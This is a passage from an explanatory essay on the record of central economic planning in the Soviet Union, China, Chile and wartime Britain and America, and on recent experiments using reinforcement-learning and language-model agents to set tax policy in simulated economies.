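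Stating the weights also exposes waste. If one programme prevents a death for every $5 million it spends and another for every $50 million, moving $50 million from the second to the first would prevent ten deaths instead of one. Someone who believes that life and money are incommensurable can still support this, because it only requires comparing deaths with deaths.

Every decision implies a weight, but that weight may be wrong, and the people deciding may not have had it in mind. A decision made by tossing Neurath's coin would imply one too. A figure based on tiny risks also doesn't apply to large ones, since someone who pays $900 to avoid a 0.01 percent risk of death would not accept certain death for $9 million. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so an agency that uses one figure for rich and poor has made a moral choice.

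Whether to count lives or years of life is another such choice. The law professor Kip Viscusi estimates that people value a year of life at $600,000 to $800,000, according to the abstract in Solum's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Saving someone with 60 years left is worth the same as saving someone with ten if planners count lives, but over three times as much if they value every year equally and discount future years at Viscusi's 3 percent rate.

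The CPSC's figure for the value of a child's life changed twice in two years. In 2024, the commission voted three to two to set it at $26 million, twice the figure for an adult, relying on five studies whose estimates ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 times the adult value. Commissioner Richard Trumka, in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, told the guidance's opponents in industry that "your values are not my values". In February 2026 the commission withdrew the guidance, calling the evidence thin and objecting that the value of a person's life would halve on their eighteenth birthday (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the studies and comments it cited had been available in 2024. An AI that set safety rules by the commission's figure would have had to rewrite them both times, even if its forecasts of how many children each rule would save had not changed.

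## What the record of central planning shows

The Soviet Union gave central planning its longest trial, from the first five-year plan in 1928 until the country broke up in 1991. A plan can fail because the planners compute badly, have false information or pursue the wrong goal, or because the people who carry it out gain by working against it. Better computers directly fix only the first of these problems. Critics who cite the Soviet record as proof against AI planning are therefore too quick, and so are supporters who answer that Soviet planners had hardly any computers.

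### Steel for the coal mines

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, drew up a "material balance" for each important product. One column showed supply from sources such as factories, imports and stocks, and the other showed demand for uses such as other industries, households and exports. If demand exceeded supply, the planners had to adjust the plan until the two matched.

Each change to the plan upset other balances. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes two tonnes of coal, and the mines wear out a tenth of a tonne of steel for every tonne of coal they dig. The plan already balances when the government asks for 10 more tonnes of steel for tractors. The planners add 10 tonnes of steel and the 20 tonnes of coal needed to make it. But digging that coal wears out 2 tonnes of steel. Replacing that steel takes 4 more tonnes of coal, which wears out another 0.4 tonnes of steel, and so on.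 In total, the plan needs 12.5 more tonnes of steel and 25 more tonnes of coal. If the planners stop after the first step, only 8 tonnes of steel are left for the tractors.

In its later decades Gosplan kept about 2,000 of these balances, and ministries and supply agencies kept thousands more. The economist Herbert Levine, who described the procedure in 1959, found that planners seldom adjusted every balance that a change affected. They preferred to tell the steelworks to use less coal per tonne, whether or not that was feasible, or to cut supplies to housing and consumer goods.

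This was a failure of computing that modern planners could avoid. Cockshott and Cottrell estimated that a 1980s supercomputer could finish the same calculation in minutes for ten million products.

Shortages spread so far because the plan assigned each factory its suppliers, not because of limits on computing. If a coal mine fell 10 percent short, the steelworks it supplied could not easily buy coal elsewhere, so it made less steel, and then the tractor factory made fewer tractors. In a market, the price of coal would have risen and the customers who needed it least would have bought less. Soviet factories protected themselves by hoarding materials, which made the shortages worse for everyone else, and by employing fixers, known as *tolkachi* ("pushers"), to barter for whatever was missing.

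Soviet archives also show that there was less planning than outsiders imagined. In *New Russian Economic History*, a survey of recent research, Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024) report that complete plans often came out late or never, that plans for different industries contradicted each other, and that officials kept correcting them afterwards. One study they describe used requests for vehicles in 1933, and the leadership's decision on each, to test whether the leaders were trying to plan the economy or were trading political favours. It rejected the planning explanation, so more computing power would not have changed who got the vehicles.

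### The heaviest chandeliers possible

Factories negotiated their targets. Gosplan sent preliminary figures down through the ministries, and each factory replied with what it could produce and what materials it would need. Managers therefore had good reason to understate their capacity and overstate their needs. Officials knew this and cut every request, which penalised managers who reported honestly. If officials cut requests by a fifth, a workshop that needed 100 hides would have to ask for 125 to get them, and would get only 80 if it asked for 100.

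Once planners set a target, managers met it in whatever way was easiest. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers possible because the plan measured output in tonnes. The same year Aleksei Larionov, the Communist Party chief of the Ryazan region, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries to the state. He kept the promise by having farms slaughter dairy cows and breeding stock, and buy meat from neighbouring regions. He received one of the country's highest honours. In 1960 the region delivered about a sixth of its new target, and Larionov killed himself.

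Weapons factories had the highest priority and the closest supervision, but they cheated too. The army stationed its own agents there to check quality. As Zhuravskaya and colleagues explain, the agents could not reject everything badly made, because the army needed the weapons. So the agents and the factories made a deal in which the factories improved the quality and the agents signed for more weapons than the army had received, at the central government's expense.

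A manager could lose out even by honestly exceeding a target, because Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output. Economists call this the ratchet effect because targets moved up easily and rarely came down. Suppose a shoe workshop's target is 100 pairs a year, and its manager earns 50 coins for meeting the target and one more for each pair above it. In a good year the workshop can make 120 pairs, but half the time machine trouble limits it to 110. If she makes 120 this year, she earns 70 coins. Next year's target will then be 120, which she has only an even chance of meeting, so she can expect 25 coins, or 95 over the two years. If she makes 102 instead, she earns 52 now and can safely earn 52 again next year by making 104. She then earns 104 coins over the two years, but the country has 18 fewer pairs of shoes this year.

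More data would make this worse, since a planner with a sensor on every machine would learn of a good month at once and could raise the next target sooner. The manager would hold back output only if she expected the planner to respond to a good month by raising her target. The remedy is a promise to leave the target alone, but she has to believe it. Kydland and Prescott described the same difficulty with a government that says it won't build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, when people expect it to build them once the houses are there.

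Khrushchev tried to improve incentives in the late 1950s by replacing the industrial ministries with more than 100 regional councils, so that he could compare regional leaders and promote the best. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that industrial growth began to affect leaders' careers. But growth rose only in regions with varied industries. It fell in specialised regions, which depended on parts from elsewhere, probably because leaders competing for promotion had little reason to supply their rivals.

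The evidence on innovation is thinner. Managers had a reason to avoid new products, since changing over slowed production and put their bonuses at risk. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, gives the example of Glavneftemash, which made two-thirds of the country's oilfield equipment and used its research facilities to fill current orders for drilling rigs. But he also describes engineers at cement plants who kept experimenting and saved fuel. Zhuravskaya and colleagues say nobody has yet systematically tested how much weak incentives held back Soviet technology.

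### Losses that the state would cover

The Hungarian economist János Kornai said that a factory has a "soft budget constraint" if it expects the state to cover its losses. Such a factory has little reason to economise. It orders as much steel and hires as many workers as it can, whatever they cost, so prices stop restraining demand. Kornai thought this was a main cause of the shortages in socialist economies.

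In 1980, according to Allen, the Soviet Union used energy equivalent to 0.95 tonnes of oil for each $1,000 of output, while Canada, which is also cold, used 0.74. By 1988 Canada's figure had fallen to 0.64 and the Soviet figure had risen to 0.99, although Soviet officials had been calling for conservation since the 1970s. Most Soviet farms, homes and factories had no meters, so nobody knew how much energy they used. Meters would have solved that information problem, but many customers could still have passed their bills to the state, which is also why raising energy prices had little effect.

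Soft budgets may have helped earlier, when millions of people had little useful work. A factory that had to cover its costs would have stopped hiring once another worker added less to the value of output than the wage, even if that worker would otherwise have been idle in a village. In Allen's simulation of the 1930s, replacing hard budgets with soft ones raised the stock of non-farm capital in 1939 by 23 percent. By 1975 the country was short of labour, and the soft budgets that had put idle people to work in 1935 encouraged factories to hoard workers.

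### Fast growth, then hardly any

Allen gives these estimates of annual growth, in percent. Productivity here means the output growth left after allowing for extra labour, capital and land.

| Years | Output | Capital | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
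| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

According to Allen, the Soviet Union was arguably the world's second most successful economy between 1928 and 1970, after Japan, among countries that started about as poor. Soviet output per person was higher than Japan's in 1950, at $2,834 compared with $1,873. By 1989 it was far lower, at $7,078 compared with $17,757, although both countries were by then investing over a third of their output.

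Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, are far more critical, finding that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for the country's investment and its people's education. Their view conflicts less with Allen's than it seems to, because Allen praises growth up to 1970, whereas they start in 1960 and judge growth relative to investment. Soviet planners succeeded in making people save and build, but what was built became less and less useful.

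Some economists blame the slowdown on a shortage of workers. If every machine needs an operator, a new machine adds nothing once everyone has a job. The share of unfilled jobs on the first shift rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 12.2 percent in 1985. Easterly and Fischer concluded that Soviet industry was unusually bad at replacing workers with machines. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found an error in their model that changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer's *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008) accepted the correction but said a modified model still supported their main conclusion.

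Allen thinks bad investment explains the figures better. From 1975 to 1985 the coal industry's capital grew by 62 percent and its workforce by a quarter, but output grew by only 4 percent. The easily reached coal was running out, and the leadership insisted on digging more in Siberia instead of importing fuel or using less. In the steel industry, the share of investment going to existing plants rose from 60 to 80 percent in the 1970s. Gosplan's own studies had shown that adding capacity at old steelworks cost 55 percent more than building on new sites.

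The steel case is the best evidence in the Soviet record that a planning AI might have done better. The information existed, and an optimiser would probably have built on the new sites. But it would still have followed the decision to dig in Siberia if its instructions included making the country self-sufficient. Allen concludes that "the plans were implemented; the problem was that they did not make sense". This describes his investment cases better than it describes the plans in the archives, many of which nobody carried out.

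It is uncertain whether even the fast growth of the 1930s owed much to planning. Zhuravskaya and colleagues conclude from recent models that Soviet industrialisation did no better than a continuation of Russia's pre-1917 growth would have. Such comparisons depend on guesses about how Russia would have developed without Soviet rule. Allen calculates that consumption per person rose by a quarter in the 1930s, but other historians dispute his estimate of the food supply.

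### Grain that existed on paper

In the early 1930s Joseph Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for industry. Historians' estimates of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 range from 5 million to 10.8 million, according to Zhuravskaya and colleagues. Ukraine had the most deaths, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population.

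Bad weather was not the main cause of the famine. A study by Natalya Naumenko found that weather explains at most 8 percent of the excess deaths in Ukraine, and collectivisation up to 52 percent. Another study found that the state took more grain from areas with more ethnic Ukrainians, and that more people died there, even after allowing for expected harvests. It suggests that the government wanted both to control the grain and to punish Ukrainians for resisting collectivisation.

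If so, the famine was largely a failure of goals. Zhuravskaya and colleagues also cite an estimate, based on the pattern of Stalin's political terror, that he would have given up about $85,000, in 2019 prices, to save one random citizen. The US Department of Transportation's figure is $14.2 million. The US is much richer, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is enormous. Even with perfect harvest data, a computer that maximised Stalin's objective function could well have let the same people starve.

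The deaths were not the price of rapid growth either. In Allen's simulation, collectivisation added only 8 percent to the capital stock of 1939.

False information did more of the damage in China. In 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to overtake the industrial countries, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain, but later statistics put it at about 200 million. Because the state set its purchases partly by what it expected farms to produce, an exaggerated report could empty a village's stores. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes, needs 70 to live on and owes the state 30 percent. If its officials report 160 tonnes, the state takes 48, and the villagers are left with 52.

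In 1959 China's grain harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes. The state collected around 40 percent of it and kept exporting grain. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) put famine deaths in the countryside at between 16.5 million and 45 million. They found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, which is the opposite of what normally happens. The reason was that the state took a larger share from productive regions and did not adjust the amount when their harvests failed.

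During the Great Leap Forward, many Chinese officials knew that villagers were starving, but reporting it could end their careers. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in July 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a purge of people who shared his doubts. A modern planner would be harder to mislead about grain, because satellites can estimate harvests without relying on officials' reports, but satellites would not have removed these officials' reasons for keeping quiet.

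### Aluminium, copper and steel

The strongest case for planning comes from two capitalist democracies at war. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, when the war used roughly two-fifths of national output. Car makers stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942 and produced engines, tanks and bombers instead.

The first attempt at planning went badly. Military buyers gave factories priority ratings for scarce materials, but so many orders received the top rating that it meant very little. The armed forces also ordered more than the country could make. The economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan showed this in 1942 by comparing the orders with estimates of national output, and after a bitter argument the military cut its programme for 1943 from about $93 billion to $80 billion. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in 1943, the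 government allocated only steel, copper and aluminium. Each agency received a fixed amount of each metal and divided it among its contractors. Almost every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so allocating them gave the government control over much of weapons production.

That design made the computing easy. It left most of the knowledge with the firms, which decided how to build the engines. The firms had good reason to cooperate because the contracts were profitable, and they knew what things cost because they had been buying and selling in markets until shortly before.

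Britain went further in directing labour, but even its food rationing used a form of market pricing. From late 1941 each person had a monthly allowance of points to spend on foods such as tinned fish and dried fruit. The Ministry of Food raised the points price of a food when it sold out and lowered the price when stocks piled up. Lange had proposed that a planning board adjust prices in much the same way.

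Wartime planning had an unusually simple goal. Most people wanted to win the war, and they could see whether the bombers were arriving. They accepted giving up new cars because they expected the sacrifice to end. Planners didn't have to discover what consumers would want in ten years. There was still waste. Ely Devons, an economist who helped plan British aircraft production, later described officials who set targets they knew were too high, as an incentive, which left other officials guessing how many propellers to order. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that American manufacturing became less productive during the war because firms had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products and work around shortages. Wartime planning produced large quantities of a few things quickly, which is a narrower achievement than maximising welfare.

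### A method without a user

The Soviet Union had linear programming before anyone else but made little use of it. Kantorovich had extended his method to the whole economy by the early 1940s, but his book on the subject did not appear until 1959. Part of the trouble was that official Marxism held that labour is the source of value, while Kantorovich's shadow prices put a value on anything scarce, such as the power in the bread-and-coats town. Western economists' interest in prices made his work look even more suspicious.

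The political climate improved after Stalin died. Kantorovich shared the Lenin Prize in 1965 and the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975, and Soviet organisations used his methods for tasks such as planning transport routes and cutting sheet metal with less waste. In a story economists often repeat, a railway carriage works in Leningrad cut its waste so much that it could no longer meet its quota for delivering scrap. Nobody used his methods to plan the whole Soviet economy, which would have required honest figures from the factories, an agreed objective function, and officials willing to follow a calculation over their own judgement.

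### A network and its rivals

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed that the Soviet Union manage its economy through a national network of computers. Peters thinks Kitov may have been the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use (*Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, 2009). Kitov wanted civilian planners to share the military's computers, and the defence ministry blocked this. The timing was otherwise good, since computers were becoming fashionable among Soviet leaders. In 1961 a group of scientists published the collection "Cybernetics in the Service of Communism" just in time for the Party congress (Gerovitch, *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*).

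Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962. His system, later known as OGAS, would have linked thousands of local computing centres to regional centres, and the regional centres to Moscow. He expected it to cost at least 20 billion roubles over 15 years and to save about five times as much. Cosmos Institute puts the cost at over a trillion dollars in today's money. At the official exchange rate of the 1960s, it comes to less than a quarter of that, though any conversion is rough because the rouble did not trade freely.

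The network was never built. Cosmos Institute attributes the rejection to the price, but historians of the project give at least as much weight to rivalry inside the government. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, follows the proposals through a "maze of Party and government agencies" that debated and rewrote them. Peters partly blames unregulated competition and infighting over resources. The finance ministry and the statistical administration both had an interest in who would run the system, and factory managers did not want to report their true stocks to Moscow. In the 1970s ministries instead built their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

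The technical design also had weaknesses. Times Higher Education's review of Peters's later book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, describes OGAS as complex and rigidly directed from above, almost the opposite of the flexible networks then being developed in the West. It might have worked badly if anyone had built it. Its failure shows that people who profit from hidden information may be able to block a system that would reveal it. The failure is not evidence about whether computers can plan an economy, because OGAS never processed a national plan.

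### Telex machines in Santiago

Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile took over hundreds of firms in the early 1970s and had trouble keeping track of them. In 1971 it invited Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to design a system to monitor them. The engineers connected much less of the economy to this system, Cybersyn, than one recent account implies. *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), from FEE, a free-market foundation in the United States, presents Cybersyn as an experiment in coordinating the entire national economy.

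Factories sent a few figures a day, such as output, fuel use and absences, by telex to a computer in Santiago. A statistical program checked them for unusual changes and sent a warning when it found one. To preserve the factory's independence, Beer wanted the warning to go to the factory first, and to higher officials only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time. By May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined the system to some degree, according to the historian Eden Medina. A separate model for simulating the whole economy remained experimental. The operations room that appears in most articles about Cybersyn was a prototype and was never used to manage anything.

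The network proved most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike across the country and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex machines around the clock to find out what each factory was short of and to direct the trucks that were still running, which helped the government keep supplies moving. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew him, and the new regime abandoned the project.

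During the strike, officials made the decisions themselves and used the telex machines to talk to each other quickly. Some admirers wrongly treat this as proof that computers can plan an economy. FEE argues instead that Cybersyn "never solved the problems it was meant to address", and points to Chile's shortages and black markets. But the same article blames those on price controls and nationalisation, which Cybersyn did not design and could not have corrected. Chile was also printing money to cover its deficits and facing American economic pressure. Cybersyn did not calculate prices or production targets for the country, although Cosmos Institute calls it a version of Lange's plan to solve the economy's equations by computer. It was a reporting system for part of Chilean industry, and it ran too briefly to show how well even that would have worked.

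### A trial nobody has run

No government has planned a whole economy with good data, modern optimisation and computers fast enough to use both. The Soviet Union lacked both the data and the machines, Chile had one small reporting system, and wartime planners worked mostly on paper. The historical record therefore cannot show how well a system with all three would calculate, and critics who treat the Soviet collapse as a test of one claim too much.

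The effects of planning are also hard to separate from those of dictatorship. East and West Germany come close to a natural experiment, since they began as one country. By 1989 an East German worker produced perhaps half as much as a West German one, but East Germans also lived under a secret police and had lost much of their industry to Soviet reparations. Every country that planned its whole economy for decades in peacetime was a one-party state where reporting bad news was very risky. A democracy might plan better, or its voters might not accept planning for long after an emergency ended.

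These gaps give little support to the case for AI planning, because the best-documented failures were of incentives and goals. Soviet weapons inspectors signed for guns that did not exist, although the state watched them more closely than almost anyone else. A camera in the factory might have caught them, but a planner would still have needed someone to act on the footage, and the inspectors' own army had wanted the arrangement. It is unclear whether managers would still hide how much they could produce from a planner that measured their machines directly, but researchers could study this in a single industry without putting a country at risk.

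## What AI systems have done with economic policy in experiments

Researchers have tested AI policymakers mostly in simulated economies. The AI usually sets only income tax rates, and simulated people decide how much to work. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for most later experiments.

### Four workers and a planner

"The AI Economist" simulates an economy of four or ten workers on a small map. They gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on her skill. Every action takes effort. Each run lasts ten tax years, and at the start of each year the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner can see incomes and trades but not skill.

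The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning: they try actions and come to repeat the ones that raise their scores. A worker's score rises with its coins and falls with its effort. The planner's score measures the welfare of the whole group, so it depends on how the workers respond to taxes. Learning is unstable because each side is adapting to the other. If the planner tried very high taxes early on, the workers might learn that working never raises their scores and stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for effort, then phased in taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

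The experiment used two welfare scores. One adds up the workers' utilities, giving more weight to workers with low incomes. A worker's utility is a number that combines their coins and their effort. The other score multiplies total income by an equality index, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

They compared the AI planner with three alternatives: no taxes, a schedule based on the US federal income tax, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. In the simplest case, where a government only wants to raise as much revenue as possible from top earners, Saez's formula for their tax rate is

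t = 1 / (1 + a × e)

Here e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's incomes rise when they keep 1 percent more of each extra coin they earn. The value of a measures how spread out top incomes are, and it equals 2 if people above the threshold earn twice the threshold on average. When a is 2, the top rate is 67 percent if e is 0.25 and 14 percent if e is 3.

Zheng and colleagues first tested their method on a problem with a known answer, because failing there would have left little reason to trust it on problems without one. They used a simpler economy in which 100 workers each chose their hours once and did not trade, which fits the assumptions behind Saez's formula for optimal tax rates. The AI planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula.

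In the economy with houses and trade, the AI planner did better than the formula. The comparison was fair to the formula, since Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities and used the one that gave it the best score. With four workers, the planner scored 8 percent higher on weighted utility and 12 percent higher on equality times income. With ten workers, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent. Two group sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the smaller gains with ten workers give little reason for confidence that the planner's advantage would hold in a country of millions.

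The formula did worse because it leaves out how one person's response to a tax affects other people. In the simulation, the most skilled worker buys wood and stone from the others. When the planner raised the tax on her bracket, she bought less, the price of materials fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although the higher rate did not apply to them. A standard statistical estimate of the elasticity was about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. In the simple version above, the first value gives a top rate of 36 percent and the second gives 14 percent.

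With four workers, the AI planner set its highest tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above. The schedule also changed when the workers started in different places on the map, and Zheng and colleagues say the simulation is too complex for an intuitive explanation of why. They regard the change as evidence that the planner adapts well. But it would be a problem for a government, which would need to know which simulated map its country resembled and could not explain the rates to taxpayers.

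### Earning nothing much this year

The simulated workers also found a way to pay less tax by varying their income from year to year. Suppose the tax is 50 percent on income between 40 and 160 coins and zero on everything below and above. A builder who earns 120 coins a year pays 40 a year, or 80 over two years. If she instead earns 40 coins in the first year and 200 in the second, her total income is the same but she pays only 60, all of it in the second year.

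Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, and their high earners learned it without any instruction. It is legal, unlike tax evasion, which is impossible in the simulation because nobody can hide income. The workers did not do it under the US-style schedule, whose rates rise with income, because doing two years' work in one would have pushed the extra income into a higher bracket. The AI planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected more than the alternatives.

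Gaming is unrealistically easy in this simulation because the timing of their work makes no difference to the simulated workers. An idle year followed by a year of double shifts is no worse for them than two ordinary years, though most people would find it worse. But real high earners can often move income between years without changing when they work, by delaying a bonus or the sale of a business, and the simulated workers cannot.

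### Workers made of language models

The workers in the AI Economist learned all their behaviour inside the simulation. In 2025, two groups of researchers used language models as the workers instead, hoping the models would behave more like people.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated 100 workers with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They drew the workers' skills from US census data and gave each worker a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The same model also acted as the planner. It was given data on how welfare had changed under earlier tax rates and proposed new ones, moving each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points at a time.

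The planner's score is the sum of each worker's utility divided by her income, so poor workers count for more. In one version, workers also lose utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and a language model decides whether each of them is satisfied. Karten and colleagues chose a penalty that halves a worker's utility when her tax rate is one bracket away from what she wants. A worker's political opinions therefore count as part of her welfare.

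In that version, the welfare score was 93 percent higher under the AI planner than under US tax rates, and 114 percent higher under rates based on Saez's approach, which the researchers tuned by trial and error. The tuned rates also scored higher than the planner's in a simpler version with three brackets. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves welfare relative to Saez, but in these results it did worse. The comparison slightly favours the Saez rates, because the researchers found them by starting from the AI's solution and improving it. An AI that finds a good starting point for an economist could still be useful.

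*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Each household is a language model that decides every month how much to work and spend. The planner, also a language model, receives every household's income and wealth, and recent figures for equality and productivity. Its instructions are to set tax rates that "build a society that you consider best for society".

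Wang and colleagues then scored the result by multiplying equality by productivity, their term for average wealth. The planner was not told to maximise that product, so the experiment partly tests whether the criteria behind its policies happen to match the researchers' formula. The planner scored about the same as the US and Saez tax schedules for the first 40 months and higher after that. Inflation settled at around 8 percent a year, which Wang and colleagues describe as healthy, although it is four times the Bank of England's target.

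The two simulations could give a government opposite answers about how abolishing income tax would affect productivity. With no taxes, productivity was the highest of any system in the AI Economist but very low in TaxAgent, where unemployment passed 10 percent. The results differ partly because one simulation measures productivity by income and the other by accumulated wealth. The households also behave differently. Those in the AI Economist learned by trial and error to maximise a formula, while those in TaxAgent responded to a written description of their circumstances.

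### Hidden skills and moving capital

Other researchers have improved the planner but kept the workers that learn by trial and error. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, used the AI Economist's map with four workers. Their planner tries to infer each worker's hidden traits, such as building skill, from how she behaves, and uses them to predict how she will respond to a tax. It achieved more equality than a standard learning algorithm, with about the same productivity. Zhang and colleagues compared it only with other algorithms, so their experiment does not show whether it would beat the US schedule or Saez's formula. People who knew that a planner was inferring their skill in order to tax them would also have a reason to hide it, as Soviet managers hid what their factories could make.

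Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, added competition between governments. Each government taxes its own households and also sets a tax on capital, and capital flows out of places that tax it more than average. If the strength of this flow is 0.5, for example, a government that sets its capital tax 10 percentage points above average loses 5 percent of its capital each period. With two governments, their method produced 4.1 percent more output and about 5 percent less inequality of income and wealth, compared with another learning algorithm rather than a real tax policy.

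The simulations have also grown larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes TaxAI, a 2024 simulator that Mi and colleagues based on US data and ran with up to 10,000 households. They later reported that an AI planner in the same simulator raised output per person to four times its level under the Saez formula and nineteen times its level under the 2022 US tax schedule. Actual US output per person did not grow nineteenfold over the whole twentieth century. It is much more likely that the simulated economy, unlike the real one, barely functions under the US schedule.

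Rawat also points out that "convergence" in most of this research means only that further training stopped changing the policy. The researchers generally haven't proved that the workers have settled on their best responses or that the planner has found the best taxes.

### What "improves welfare" means in each experiment

Each of these planners did well by a score that its designers chose, and the scores differ.

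| Experiment | What the score rewards | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first score | Utility, with more weight on low incomes | 2 to 8% above the Saez formula |
| Zheng and colleagues, second score | Equality × total income | 8.6 to 12% above the Saez formula |
| Karten and colleagues | Utility divided by income, less a penalty for disliking the taxes | 93% above US rates, but below tuned Saez rates |
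| Wang and colleagues | Equality × average wealth | Best of four systems in the later months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Equality × productivity | Above two other learning algorithms |
| Guo and colleagues | Equality × the logarithm of output | More output and equality than another algorithm |

Similar scoring formulas can rank the same policies differently. Suppose one tax policy produces an output of 100 coins and an equality index of 0.8, and another produces 200 coins and an index of 0.5. The second policy scores higher on equality times output, by 100 to 80, but the first scores higher on equality times the natural logarithm of output, by 3.7 to 2.6, because doubling output raises its logarithm only slightly.

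The logarithmic score can also rank policies differently depending on the unit of output. If a statistician records output in hundreds of coins, the two outputs become 1 and 2, and the scores become 0 and 0.35. The second policy now scores higher, although nothing in the economy has changed. Neurath made the same complaint about adding up food, housing and health. The dependence on units does no harm inside a simulation that never changes them, but it makes the score hard to interpret outside one.

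The percentages in the table cannot be ranked against each other. Rawat calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because the ranking of tax schedules depends on the welfare score. Zheng and colleagues' own figures support him. The Saez formula always beat the US-style schedule on weighted utility, but the US-style schedule often scored higher on equality multiplied by income.

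### A rule that players voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind avoided writing a welfare formula by training an AI to design a rule that real people would vote for.

Many people played an online investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player typically received more coins than the others. Each player decided how many coins to put in a common fund and kept the rest. The fund then grew by 60 percent, and a rule divided it among the players. Suppose one player receives 10 coins and puts in 4, while the other three receive 4 each and put in all of them. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6.

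- An equal split gives everyone 6.4 coins.
- Returning to each player what her own coins earned also gives everyone 6.4, because each put in 4.
- Dividing the fund by the share of her coins that each player put in gives the richer player 3 coins and the others about 7.5 each.

The researchers first recorded how people played and voted, and trained simulated players to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the simulated players' votes. Finally, new human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which one to keep using. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three rules in the example.

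The AI's rule was closest to the third rule, because it based payouts on how much players gave relative to what they had. But it was harsher on players who held back, returning almost nothing to those who put in less than about half of their coins. In the example, the richer player would have lost most of her 4 coins.

Poorer players usually outnumbered richer ones, so a rule that favoured them had an advantage in the vote. That can't be the whole explanation, because an equal split also tends to help poorer players, and it lost. Players seem to have disliked paying people who contributed little. Winning a vote doesn't necessarily make a rule good for welfare, and players had much less at stake than they would with a real tax.

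In a follow-up in Nature Communications in 2025, Koster and colleagues had an AI hand out resources from a shared pool that would run dry unless players gave enough back. This time they trained it to maximise the players' total gains instead of their votes. The AI learned to give more when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to players who had not reciprocated. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar but simpler rule, which players preferred to the AI's own. This may be the most practical use of AI in these experiments, because it produced a rule that people could explain and test.

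### The Lucas critique

Fernández-Villaverde objected to training an AI on past economic data because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976.

The builder who games her taxes is an example. Suppose she has always earned 120 coins a year and paid a flat tax of 25 percent, which comes to 60 coins over two years. The treasury sees a steady income in its records, so it predicts that a new tax of 50 percent on income between 40 and 160 coins will raise 80 from her over two years. But she now earns 40 coins in one year and 200 in the next, and pays 60, the same as before. Better statistics would not have helped, because she had no reason to shift income between years under the flat tax, so the records contain no example of her doing it.

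Zheng and colleagues say that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", since the workers learn new behaviour whenever the taxes change. This is true inside the simulation, and it is an advance over extrapolating from old records, because their planner had to deal with tax gaming that no data set contained.

The claim is too strong outside the simulation. A model of this kind predicts people's responses correctly only if it represents their tastes, abilities and opportunities accurately. Zheng and colleagues chose the simulated workers' skills and dislike of effort so that the income distribution had roughly the same shape as that of the US in 2018. Many combinations of tastes and skills could produce that distribution, and people with different tastes would respond differently to a new tax. The workers also practise for far longer than any taxpayer could, since training used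 up to a billion samples of experience. At best, the simulation shows how people would behave once they had fully adapted to a tax, and gives little information about the years when they were still adapting.

The problem also arises with language models, because they learned about work and taxes from text that people wrote under existing policies. They may be least reliable about taxes unlike any that people have written about. Karten and colleagues suggest that letting their simulated workers vote for a new planner mitigates the critique, because the rules can then evolve with the economy. But although elections let a society replace a failed policy, they don't help anyone predict how people will respond to the next one.

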